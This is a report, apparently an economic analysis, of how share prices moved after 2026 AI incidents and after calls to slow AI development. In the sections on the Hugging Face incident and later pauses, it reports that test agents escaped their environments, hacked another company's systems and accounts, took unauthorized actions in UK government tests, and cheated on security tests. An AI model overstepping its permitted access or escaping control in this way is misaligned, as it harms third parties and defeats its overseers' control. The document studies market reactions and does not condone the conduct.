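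*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents, including court-ordered damages and temporary bans on selling particular AI products. Most such penalties fall on the company responsible. For example, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let its rival Waymo keep operating.

Losses from AI failures are often too small to detect in share prices. *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (The Star, 2025) reports that the consulting firm EY surveyed 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion and estimated the companies' combined losses from deploying AI at $4.4 billion. That is about $4.5 million per company, or 0.45% of the value of a company worth $1 billion. Even Meta's $650 million settlement over face recognition in Illinois was less than 0.1% of its market value at the time. Regulators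 can impose much larger penalties, with the EU's AI Act allowing fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual revenue for prohibited uses of AI.

Harm to outsiders affects a company's share price only if somebody can make the company pay for it, or if it drives customers away. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in SEC filings, in which companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 67% of system failures, the filings covered the type of risk involved, but they did so for only 2% of cases of harm to society at large, such as disinformation. A company's share price can therefore stay flat after an AI failure that seriously harms people who don't own the shares.

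If an AI failure lowers only the responsible company's share price, that is little evidence of whether investors fear a loss of control over AI that would hurt most companies at once. Someone who divides her savings equally among 500 companies loses only 0.02% when one company's shares fall 10%, but spreading her savings wouldn't protect her from such an event. The share prices of the company's rivals and of companies in other industries are better evidence.

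These spillovers complicate lawsuits over one company's losses. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that an industry index used to calculate normal returns may already include the reaction to the news. A researcher studying investors' general fear of AI would want to measure that reaction instead of subtracting it.

Rivals' share prices are also hard to interpret, because rivals may gain the customers that the responsible company loses. If one of ten equally valuable companies in an industry loses 5% of its value after an AI failure, and the other nine split the lost business equally, each rival gains about 0.56%. If the failure also makes investors more afraid of AI, and this fear lowers every company's value by 0.56%, the rivals' share prices won't change. If their share prices do fall, the reason may be that investors expect regulators to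 impose costly rules on the whole industry, whether or not investors think the rules are necessary.

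## Share prices after AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into another company's computers without being told to. This was a control incident, unlike Bard's telescope error and Zillow's bad house prices, which were ordinary failures. The incident and the disclosures that followed are the most direct test so far of whether control risk moves share prices.

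OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models looked for the test answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, concluded that a research model the company had never planned to release was mainly responsible, and described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

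### When investors learned of it

The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Investors did not know about it then, so price changes on those days are a sample of ordinary noise. The noise was considerable, with Nvidia's shares rising 4.03% on July 10 and falling 3.45% on July 13, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026).

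On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but the company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

The July 21 announcement is more useful than the first for studying control risk. After the first announcement, investors could have assumed that criminals were directing the agent, which would have made the attack a case of misuse. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Hugging Face itself suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, but its co-founder said this only after OpenAI had come forward. By July 21 investors already knew about the break-in, so they mainly learned that the agent was OpenAI's and that no human had ordered the attack.

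OpenAI's statement was public by 4:37 p.m. New York time, when a forum user linked to it (mountainofmeat (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*). US stock exchanges close at 4 p.m. OpenAI may have published the statement shortly before the close, but July 22 was the first full trading day for US investors to respond.

The table shows price changes around the main disclosures. The cybersecurity fund is the First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity ETF, which owns shares in many security companies. Its closing prices come from YCharts' *First Trust Nasdaq Cybersecurity ETF (CIBR)* (2026). Figures in parentheses subtract the change in the S&P 500, which assumes an alpha of zero and a beta of one. The fund's daily changes and the subtractions are this report's own calculations. A dash means no citable closing price was available.

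| Trading days | News | S&P 500 | Nvidia | Cybersecurity fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face reports an attack | −1.5% | −4.6% (−3.1%) | – |
| July 22 | First full day after OpenAI names its models | −0.1% | +2.3% (+2.4%) | −1.4% (−1.2%) |
| July 27 | Hugging Face's technical report | – | −5.0% | +0.8% |
| July 28 | OpenAI adds details | – | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| July 29 | Press coverage of both reports | – | −3.6% | −0.5% |
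| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute reports further cases | – | – | +4.3% |

### A Chinese model and a rogue agent in the same two days

Investors appeared to react strongly to Hugging Face's announcement. Over July 16 and 17, Nvidia trailed the S&P 500 by 3.1 percentage points. Taboga's figures for the same two days imply that Meta trailed the index by 3.7 points and Alphabet by 5.0 points.

But Taboga was studying the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which happened in the same two days. Competition from the new model explains the whole pattern well, including the much larger falls at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two companies that had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face. Share prices may also have reacted slightly to the attack, but nobody could separate that from the reaction to Kimi K3 using daily prices.

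No citable closing prices are available for Microsoft or SoftBank on those days. The gap matters less because investors had no reason in mid-July to connect the attack with OpenAI.

### The day after OpenAI named its models

On July 22 the S&P 500 fell 10 points, or 0.14%, to 7,499, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as market awaits key earnings* (2026). ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/22/2026* (2026) reports that the index swung between small gains and losses during the day, so it did not plunge early and then recover by the close.

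Nvidia's shares rose 2.3%, an ordinary move of about one standard deviation of its daily price changes between June 30 and July 15. One explanation is that Super Micro Computer, which builds AI servers, had reported gross margins of 16%, double the forecast, according to Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI*. Super Micro's shares rose nearly 20% and Dell's rose 9%. Good news for AI server makers is usually good for Nvidia, which sells them chips. Nvidia then lost 1.6% on July 23, leaving a gain of 0.7% over the two days.

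The cybersecurity fund fell 1.4% on July 22 and another 1.8% the next day. This is a little surprising, because an AI break-in could frighten companies into buying more security software. However, software shares in general were weak on July 22, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings* (2026), and most security companies sell software. A change of 1.4% is also common for this fund, which moved by at least that much on 8 of 13 trading days between August 5 and August 21.

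Alphabet and Meta are harder to assess because no citable closing price is available for either. Both belong to the S&P 500's communication services sector, which fell 1.29%, about 1.2 percentage points more than the index. If investors had concluded that any advanced model might do what OpenAI's had done, they would have marked down other developers, and the sector's fall is roughly consistent with that. But Alphabet was due to report quarterly results that evening, and investors were nervous about whether its AI spending was paying off, which explains a fall of this size at least as well.

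Microsoft also announced a larger partnership with the French AI developer Mistral on July 21, so even with a closing price for July 22, an event study would have to account for announcements about two different AI labs.

SoftBank's closing share price on July 22 would have been the best test, but no citable record of it is available. SoftBank's shareholders indirectly own a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's statement was out by 5:37 a.m. Tokyo time that day, hours before trading began, so the close would have reflected their first reaction.

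On the second day, July 23, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to *AI-agenterna gick till attack under test, igen* (Hannasdotter, 2026). Investors who sold AI shares that day may have been worried about rogue AI, regulation, or Alphabet's results.

### Nvidia's fall on July 27

Nvidia's 5.0% loss on July 27 is the largest fall in the table and the most obvious possible sign of fear. Forlini gives the same date for Hugging Face's technical report.

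There are several problems with attributing Nvidia's fall on July 27 to Hugging Face's report. Forlini read the report on the evening of July 28, and if Hugging Face published it after US markets closed on July 27, the first trading day after publication was July 28, when Nvidia rose 0.3%. The report also mostly added detail to a story that had been public for almost a week. For it to have caused the fall, investors would have had to react little when OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company, then sell when they read how the attack happened. And because Nvidia's shares often move by several percent, choosing July 27 for its large fall could make almost any news seem to have caused a reaction.

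In its July 28 update, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but it also disclosed the four other accounts. When reporters asked Sam Altman the next day whether OpenAI's agents had hacked any more systems, he said they might have. Nvidia fell 3.6% that day and rose 2.7% the day after.

Microsoft's shares were up 14% on July 30, according to Bowman (2026) in *ii view*, after the company reported that quarterly revenue had risen 18% and earnings per share 23%. An event window for Microsoft that included July 30 would therefore reflect almost entirely the reaction to those results. A gain over that window would not be evidence that shareholders saw the hacking described in OpenAI's update as good news.

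### Anthropic, Meta and the UK's tests

The incident prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a model had reached other organizations' live systems. Hannasdotter also describes a Meta model that accessed a system because of another company's configuration mistake. Both disclosures were public by August 7, but matching them with share prices would require knowing the day, and preferably the hour, of each announcement.

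Meta's case is worth a proper event study because Meta was a publicly traded AI developer, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. However, a minor intrusion would barely change the value of such a large company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own incident report on August 4. In ten of the 122 hacking exercises it ran between July 25 and July 28, agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute found no resulting harm. The agents went beyond what the institute had allowed, so this was a control incident, though not strictly an escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. It was also evidence that the problem wasn't confined to one company's badly built test environment.

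SoftBank's shares fell 3.06% on August 4, according to Google Finance's *SoftBank Group Corp*. Unless the institute published its report unusually early, the fall came before the report rather than in response to it. Trading in Tokyo ended at 3:30 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in London.

In New York, the cybersecurity fund rose 4.3%, its largest one-day change between July 21 and August 21. CrowdStrike, one of the biggest security companies, also closed 4.3% higher, up from $202.54 to $211.22 (CrowdStrike, 2026). But the fund had already gained 5.8% over the previous three trading days, so the rally began before the report. Without a figure for the S&P 500, it is also unclear how much of the rise was specific to security companies.

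One explanation, from Hannasdotter in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, is that investors now see autonomous hacking as a source of new orders for security companies, when they used to see it as a threat to their business. She cites CNBC figures showing that between April and June CrowdStrike's shares rose 95% and those of its competitor Palo Alto Networks rose 113%, each stock's best quarter ever.

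Those gains came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't be a reaction to it. Investors may have been responding to the new models' hacking abilities, which were already well known. The fund's 3.2% fall over July 22 and 23 also doesn't fit well with the idea that investors saw rogue agents as good for security companies. If they did, they took more than a week to reach that view. In any case, buying security shares requires only a belief that hacking will increase, which an investor can hold without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

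### The disclosures of late August and October

On August 26, OpenAI published its full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published an independent investigation. No citable share prices from that day are available for the companies most affected.

The disclosures continued in early October, when Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported activity involving many organizations besides Hugging Face. The article appeared around the time of a disappointing US jobs report and a sharp bond sell-off, either of which could easily have moved the whole stock market. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

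The only citable price from around the time of those case reports is for the cybersecurity fund. It stood at $99.61 on October 19, and ETF Central's *First Trust NASDAQ Cybersecurity ETF* (2026) listed its one-week return as −10.18%. That return covers a whole week and isn't adjusted for the market, so it can't be tied to a particular announcement, and a fund that had gained almost 39% since January could have fallen for many reasons. The loss is therefore at most weak evidence against the idea that each new report of rogue agents brings security companies more orders.

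### What the incident cost OpenAI

The direct cost seems to have been small. OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the company had used 3 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run AI models) to examine what its agents had done. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three experts valued that computing time at between $4 million and $15 million. Forlini herself guesses about $7 million, and she notes that OpenAI may have taken the time out of its existing research budget, in which case it spent nothing extra.

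A $15 million bill for OpenAI would lower SoftBank's value by about 0.001%, too little for shareholders to notice. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), so its share of the bill would be about $2 million. SoftBank was worth 29.86 trillion yen on August 4, or roughly $200 billion at 150 yen to the dollar.

The indirect costs could be much larger. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and an employee said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. Hacking another company is a serious crime when a person does it, but it is unclear how the law treats a company whose AI does it unprompted. Forlini also expected the incident to affect the price of OpenAI's initial public offering, which Altman postponed in September.

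If these events had reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, SoftBank's stake would have lost $13 billion, or about 6.5% of SoftBank's own value, which would be visible in its share price. A $10 billion loss at OpenAI would lower SoftBank's value by only 0.65%, too little to distinguish from the ordinary movements of a share that can fall 3% in a day.

### Did investors see anything to fear?

Perhaps prices barely moved on July 22 because investors didn't think a catastrophe had become more likely. They had some grounds for that view. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, and the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hannasdotter writes that experts quoted by TechCrunch thought OpenAI had set up its test environment badly, which a company can fix. Investors may also have been expecting such an incident. Nusca's roundup of that morning's technology news included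 a report that every leading AI model had tried to cheat in security tests.

Other people were much more alarmed. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the incident a warning shot. OpenAI used the same phrase in August.

The market's reaction puts a rough limit on how far investors shared this alarm. In the earlier example, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual extinction risk lowered a share's price by 2.4%. For the S&P 500 on July 22, that would have meant a fall of about 180 points, but the index fell only 10. Only good news worth more than 2% of the market, arriving the same day, could have hidden such a change in beliefs. Xinhua's account of the day mostly covers tariffs, fighting with Iran and a 3% rise in the oil price, none of which would have been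 good news for investors.

So OpenAI's announcement probably did not make investors raise their estimate of the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points. But an increase of 0.01 percentage points would have lowered the index by only 18 points, which is too little to detect in a single day's trading.

Bond yields might help here, but a researcher would need to use yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS), because higher oil prices can raise ordinary Treasury yields by increasing expected inflation.

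### Danger as a sign of power

Investors might have been both frightened and impressed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has always described its models as dangerous, and that its investors take this to mean the models are powerful. An agent that can break into a well-defended company by itself could presumably do much useful work, and excitement about that may have offset any fear.

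This is plausible for Nvidia and Alphabet but less so for the market as a whole, because many companies would suffer in an AI disaster but gain little from a slightly better hacking agent. Their shares should have fallen on July 22, but six of the 11 sectors in the S&P 500 rose, led by utilities (2.29%) and materials (1.45%). Utilities are an imperfect comparison because they sell electricity to data centers, but it is hard to see why investors afraid of losing control of AI would buy shares in companies that make chemicals and packaging.

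Option prices could provide a better test. Investors who have become both more afraid and more hopeful are less sure what a company will be worth, so they should pay more for options that pay out after a large move in either direction, even if the share price hasn't changed. Alphabet would be a poor choice for July 22, because its options would have reflected uncertainty about the results due that evening.

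### Losses at companies without shares

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were all private in July, so much of the damage fell on firms with no public share price. Shareholders in listed companies had little reason to sell if they thought the problem was limited to OpenAI, and some might have hoped their companies would win OpenAI's customers.

SoftBank is the main exception, and its shares can react to news about OpenAI. They fell 11.2% on September 14, after Altman backed a call to slow AI development (Chan, 2026, *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge*). If SoftBank's shares hardly moved on July 22, that would suggest investors cared much more about a slowdown than about the incident.

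OpenAI's models had reached the internet through a flaw in a product made by JFrog, a listed software company, and OpenAI named the product on July 28. A fall in JFrog's shares would indicate that investors expected suppliers to lose business over such incidents, but it would be weak evidence of fear of AI in general.

Private ownership can explain why OpenAI's own losses didn't appear in share prices, but not why the index stayed flat, because a danger to the entire economy would threaten listed companies as much as private ones. The best explanation is that investors thought the costs would fall mainly on OpenAI and did not become much more afraid of a wider disaster.

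Anthropic's listing in November fits this view. Its model had taken 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions in the UK's tests, and the results had been public for more than three months. The shares still opened about a third above the offer price. The incidents may have lowered the price, but they didn't deter many buyers.

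## Share prices after warnings and moves to slow AI development

Calls to slow AI development have moved share prices much more visibly than the incidents that prompted them. On September 14, 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for slower progress, an index of chipmakers fell almost 6%, and two of the largest cybersecurity companies gained more than 13%. Earlier warnings, some signed by the same people, had no such effect.

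### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. On November 17, OpenAI's board removed Altman about half an hour before US exchanges closed, so most of the reaction came the following Monday.

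| Trading day | News | Nvidia | Microsoft | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 29, 2023 | Press reports of the pause letter | +2.2% | +1.9% | +1.4% |
| May 30, 2023 | Extinction statement | +3.0% | −0.5% | 0.0% |
| November 17, 2023 | OpenAI removes Altman | −0.4% | −1.7% | +0.1% |
| November 20, 2023 | Microsoft says it will hire Altman | +2.3% | +2.1% | +0.7% |

Both companies beat the index on the day of the pause letter. On the day of the extinction statement, Nvidia rose 3.0% and its market value briefly passed $1 trillion for the first time. Six days earlier the company had forecast far higher sales than analysts expected, and investors were still buying. Nvidia then fell 5.7% on May 31, leaving it down 2.9% over the two days. The shares were too volatile for either the one-day or the two-day figure to be useful evidence about extinction risk.

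The fall in Microsoft's shares in November looks more like a real reaction, since the company depended heavily on OpenAI's models. But the shares recovered the whole loss once Microsoft said it would hire Altman. Investors who had sold because they thought the dispute revealed a danger would have had little reason to buy again on that news.

Investors also had good reasons to ignore the first two warnings. Most people who signed the pause letter didn't run AI labs, and no leading lab paused. The extinction statement contained no request to slow AI development.

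### The sell-off of September 14, 2026

The September 2026 call to slow AI development came from people who decide how fast labs work. On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Altman and Musk agreed with him.

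US exchanges were closed, so investors had the rest of the weekend to think before they could trade. On Sunday, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers expected the warning to hurt chipmakers at first but have little long-term effect.

The table shows closing changes for September 14. The S&P 500 and Nasdaq figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The figures for Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and ASML come from 郑's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese business site Yicai. Those for the chip index and the two security companies come from 정's *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The rest come from Choe.

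| | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% |
| AMD | −4.4% |
| Broadcom | −4.77% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −5.25% |
| ASML (chipmaking machines) | −7.25% |
| SoftBank | −10.7% |
| SpaceX | −2% |
| Adobe | +5.3% |
| Intuit | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | +7.8% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13.1% |
| CrowdStrike | +13.9% |

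The losses were worldwide. 樊 (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元*, reports a preliminary estimate that makers of chips and other AI hardware lost more than $500 billion in market value. In South Korea, SK Hynix fell 6.4% and Samsung 4.1%.

### Could the falls be chance?

Nvidia lost $177 billion in value after the slowdown call, but the fall wasn't statistically unusual. Subtracting the S&P 500's change leaves an abnormal return of −2.9%, about 1.3 standard deviations based on Nvidia's typical daily movement of roughly 2.3% in early July. On August 27 the shares had risen 8.74% after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. That rise added $441.5 billion in value, two and a half times the later loss.

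Nvidia had also been falling before the weekend. 郑 reports that its shares lost 8.32% over the five trading days that ended on September 14, so they had lost about 5.1% over the first four. By then, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and several other researchers had spoken out. If investors sold because of those warnings, Monday's fall understates the reaction. But Choe notes that AI shares had been under pressure for some time because investors thought they had become too expensive. Part of Monday's fall could have been a continuation of that trend.

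The fall in the broad market was also ordinary. The Nasdaq fell more than four times as much, 2.6%, on October 22, in a sell-off that AsiaOne's *Sharp drops for AI stocks overwhelm markets worldwide as oil prices jump* (2026) links to AI shares and oil prices. Chip shares also fell sharply on July 17, when Applied Materials lost 5.6%. In *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*, Choe (2026) attributes that day's losses to high share prices, doubts about future demand and a new Chinese model.

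The difference between groups of companies was much more unusual. A fund of software and cybersecurity shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the widest one-day gap on record according to the Dow Jones figures that 정 cites. Both funds date from 2001, so the record covers about 25 years of trading days, which serve as a placebo test. Technology shares were unusually volatile in 2026, which made a record more likely, but something that day clearly made investors prefer software to chips.

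Some of the gap had another cause. Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Rallied While AI Stocks Sank* mentions that investors were also reacting to a security breach at Revolut, a financial technology company. The breach could easily have lifted security shares, but it is a much less likely reason to buy Autodesk, which makes design software, or Intuit, which makes tax and bookkeeping software.

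### Why slower training might mean fewer chips

Most analysts attributed the fall in chip shares to the prospect of lost sales. Labs train new models on huge numbers of chips and may need fewer if they train less. Emmanuel Cau of Barclays said investors were asking whether companies would cut capital spending for safety reasons. Charu Chanana of Saxo said AI share prices reflected expectations of continued rapid improvement in models as well as strong demand.

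Nvidia's shares could fall 2.9% even if investors thought a slowdown unlikely. If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, a 2.9% loss means investors raised their estimate of its probability by about ten percentage points. If it would cut the value by only 10%, they raised it by 29 points. The share price alone doesn't show whether investors saw a small chance of a disaster for Nvidia or a larger chance of a setback.

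Shares in companies that supply chipmakers fell further than Nvidia's. ASML lost 7.25%, and two other Dutch equipment makers, ASM International and BE Semiconductor, lost 10% and 8.2%. This makes sense if investors expected chip sales to grow more slowly rather than collapse. A chipmaker that owns 100 machines, replaces ten each year and wants to expand by 20% buys 30 machines. If it decides to expand by only 10%, it buys 20, so the equipment maker loses a third of its orders although the chipmaker is still growing.

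Memory companies have a similar problem because they must plan new factories years ahead. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to invest more than $500 billion in new production in South Korea, according to 樊. Chanana warned that there could be too much memory if this capacity arrives faster than demand grows.

The losses even reached Siemens Energy, which makes turbines that supply data centers with electricity. It fell more than 8%.

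Some analysts replied that investors had misunderstood where demand for chips comes from. A model needs chips every time somebody uses it (inference), and AI agents use far more computing power than a chatbot that answers a single question. The research firm Bernstein argued that slowing development is different from pausing it, that inference drives most current demand for AI chips and that supply is short, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Moadel (2026) pointed out that morning, in *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff as Anthropic and OpenAI Chiefs Urge Slower*, that none of the largest buyers had cut its spending.

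This reply is strong for the next year or two, when chipmakers can probably sell whatever they produce. It is weaker for the distant profits that make up most of a fast-growing company's value. People use AI more partly because models improve, so slower training today could eventually reduce inference too.

### Which companies gained

If investors were mainly worried about lost chip sales, the companies that buy the chips should have done better, and several did. By late morning Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Alphabet's and Meta's gains probably lasted until the close, because the S&P 500 sector that contains them finished the day 2.79% higher.

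Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that a slowdown could help these companies because they have to keep building data centers while AI improves quickly. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the revenue from what they already own, as Amazon did with its warehouses after the pandemic.

Amazon was down about 1.6% that morning. It owns a stake in Anthropic, which might lose revenue by slowing down, but Alphabet owns one too. Oil had also risen sharply, and expensive fuel hurts an online store more than a search engine.

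The gains at Adobe, Intuit and Autodesk fit the same explanation, because slower progress would give software companies more time to adapt to the AI competition investors had feared earlier in the year.

The falls in two Chinese labs' share prices are harder to explain, because other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, as technology analyst Dan Ives argued. Zhipu AI fell 9.08% in Hong Kong and MiniMax fell 6.52%, according to 财新网. Zhipu had just announced that it would raise about $5 billion, partly by selling new shares, which could explain its fall. MiniMax may have fallen because investors sold AI shares as a group before considering how the companies differed.

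SoftBank's fall had at least two possible causes. Altman had backed a slowdown, and he had also said OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which would delay any cash SoftBank might get from its stake. If SoftBank was still worth about $200 billion, as in August, it lost roughly $21 billion. For its 13% stake to explain all of that, OpenAI would have had to lose about $165 billion in value. Investors may well have thought a slowdown would cost OpenAI that much. But SoftBank's shares had also fallen in June on reports of a delayed listing, when nobody was proposing a slowdown of this kind.

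### Were investors afraid of AI?

If investors fear an AI disaster, Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet should lower nearly all share prices. But the prospect of slower AI development, also in his essay, should raise the share prices of companies that have little to do with AI, because it makes a disaster less likely.

S&P 500 companies outside technology and communication services hardly moved as a group. They fell by about 0.35% on average, weighted by value, assuming technology makes up about a third of the index and communication services a tenth. Health care gained 1.35%, industrial companies lost 1.44%, and Choe reports that more shares in the index rose than fell.

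Even if fear of extinction had caused the whole 0.35% fall, investors would have raised their estimate of the annual risk by only about 0.015 percentage points, by the same arithmetic as for July 22. Investors also had other reasons to sell, since Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel that morning and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday.

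The simpler explanation is that most investors didn't change their minds much about whether AI would kill them, since it would be quite a coincidence if fear and relief had both been large and cancelled out.

Bond yields are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Slower development should lower yields, and a greater fear of extinction should raise them. The 10-year Treasury yield rose from 4.96% on Friday to 5.00% on Monday morning, then finished at 4.98%. It fell back as oil prices dropped from their highs, so oil explains both the rise and the fall better than AI does.

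A comparison with May 2023 also suggests that investors reacted to the proposed slowdown rather than to the danger. Altman and Amodei warned of grave danger both times, but Nvidia rose in 2023, when they didn't propose building AI more slowly, and fell in 2026, when they did. Two days can't settle the matter, especially as Nvidia was already rallying in 2023 and declining in 2026, but the difference is what one would expect if investors cared mainly about how many chips the labs would buy.

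The rise in cybersecurity shares is the best evidence that some investors took the warnings seriously. Amodei had emphasized AI's hacking abilities, and more hacking should mean more orders for security companies. Okta, which manages logins, rose 12.0%, and SailPoint, which controls what employees can access, rose 15.3%. But the investment bank Evercore ISI gave a more modest reason for optimism, that customers would still need security and monitoring even if AI development slowed. Like the early August rally in security shares, the gains also don't show whether any concern about AI was over misuse or control risk.

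### Were they afraid of regulation?

Policy risk is the risk that governments will restrict what AI companies may build or sell. It is separate from control risk, the risk of losing control of AI, although the same news often involves both. An investor who thinks AI is perfectly safe may still sell Nvidia shares if she expects Congress to limit AI training, while one who worries about control risk may welcome such a law.

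President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown before US trading opened on Monday because he was worried about losing the country's lead over China. Later that day he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also called claims that AI would take over the world a hoax, according to 樊, and promised that nobody would stop the industry during his term.

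The chip index was down almost 6% in the late morning and still closed down 5.86%, although Trump's response should have helped chip shares if investors had mainly feared a government order. The Nasdaq recovered more than half of its early 1.3% loss, but easing oil prices around midday and gains outside the chip industry contributed to that recovery.

The regulation theory also fits poorly with which companies' shares rose. New rules on advanced models would apply to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and all three were gaining that morning. US senators were negotiating a bill that would make AI companies prove they had taken reasonable precautions. Such a law would impose costs directly on developers but might barely affect how many chips they buy, so developers' shares would probably fall more than chipmakers'.

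One version of the theory fits better. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued that large labs use warnings like these to hold back smaller competitors. If investors agreed, they might buy shares of big companies that can afford to comply with strict rules and sell those of small developers such as MiniMax. That could explain the gains at Alphabet and Microsoft, but not why investors would sell ASML, unless they also expected the protected companies to buy fewer chips.

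Lost sales therefore best explain why chipmakers' shares fell that day, their suppliers' shares fell further, and the shares of chip buyers and software companies rose. Fear of AI may still have mattered indirectly, because the labs' leaders said they wanted to slow down because of the danger. An investor can lose money on that decision whether or not she thinks they are right.

### How long the reaction lasted

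On Tuesday the S&P 500 lost another 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the falls to the expected rate rise. Moadel's *CrowdStrike Advances 3% as the AI Security Bid Outruns a Falling Tech* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike was up a further 3% that afternoon, while Palo Alto Networks barely moved.

The Federal Reserve raised rates on Wednesday. On Thursday the chip index gained 3.14%, and 金融界's *美股收涨，半导体板块暴力反弹* (2026) gives several reasons, including lower bond yields and a unanimous Federal Reserve. Intel rose 7.67% after its chief executive said the company could meet only half of customer demand. That statement was direct evidence for analysts' view that demand still exceeded supply.

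The chip index rose another 2.78% on Friday, according to *道指迎半年最惨一周！* (樊, 2026). Together the two gains almost matched Monday's loss, although no citable figures are available for Tuesday and Wednesday. The Nasdaq finished the week 0.7% higher, while the S&P 500 fell about 0.1%.

The pattern reversed the following week, when the Nasdaq gained 2.36% as chip shares surged and software shares sank (Holloway, 2026, *The Weekly Close*). Investors may have decided that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. Luria had said from the start that labs aren't slowing down until they announce a halt to training, and Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies holding back while their rivals kept investing. Or investors may have cared more about interest rates and Intel's customers. Either way, very little of the reaction would remain if it were measured over two weeks instead of one day.

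### Pauses and government orders

Share prices have reacted less clearly to actual pauses than to the call of September 12. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would delay training its most advanced models for two weeks. Nvidia's shares were then in the middle of a seven-day losing streak, according to Yicai. But the streak had begun on August 14, and investors were nervous about Nvidia's coming results. The shares rose 8.74% on August 27.

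The second pause began with an incident on Sunday, September 20, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). The company announced the pause within hours of disclosing other incidents on Friday, September 25, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). By then US markets had closed for the weekend. Investors didn't know about the pause during that week's chip rally, so the rally doesn't show that they were unconcerned about it.

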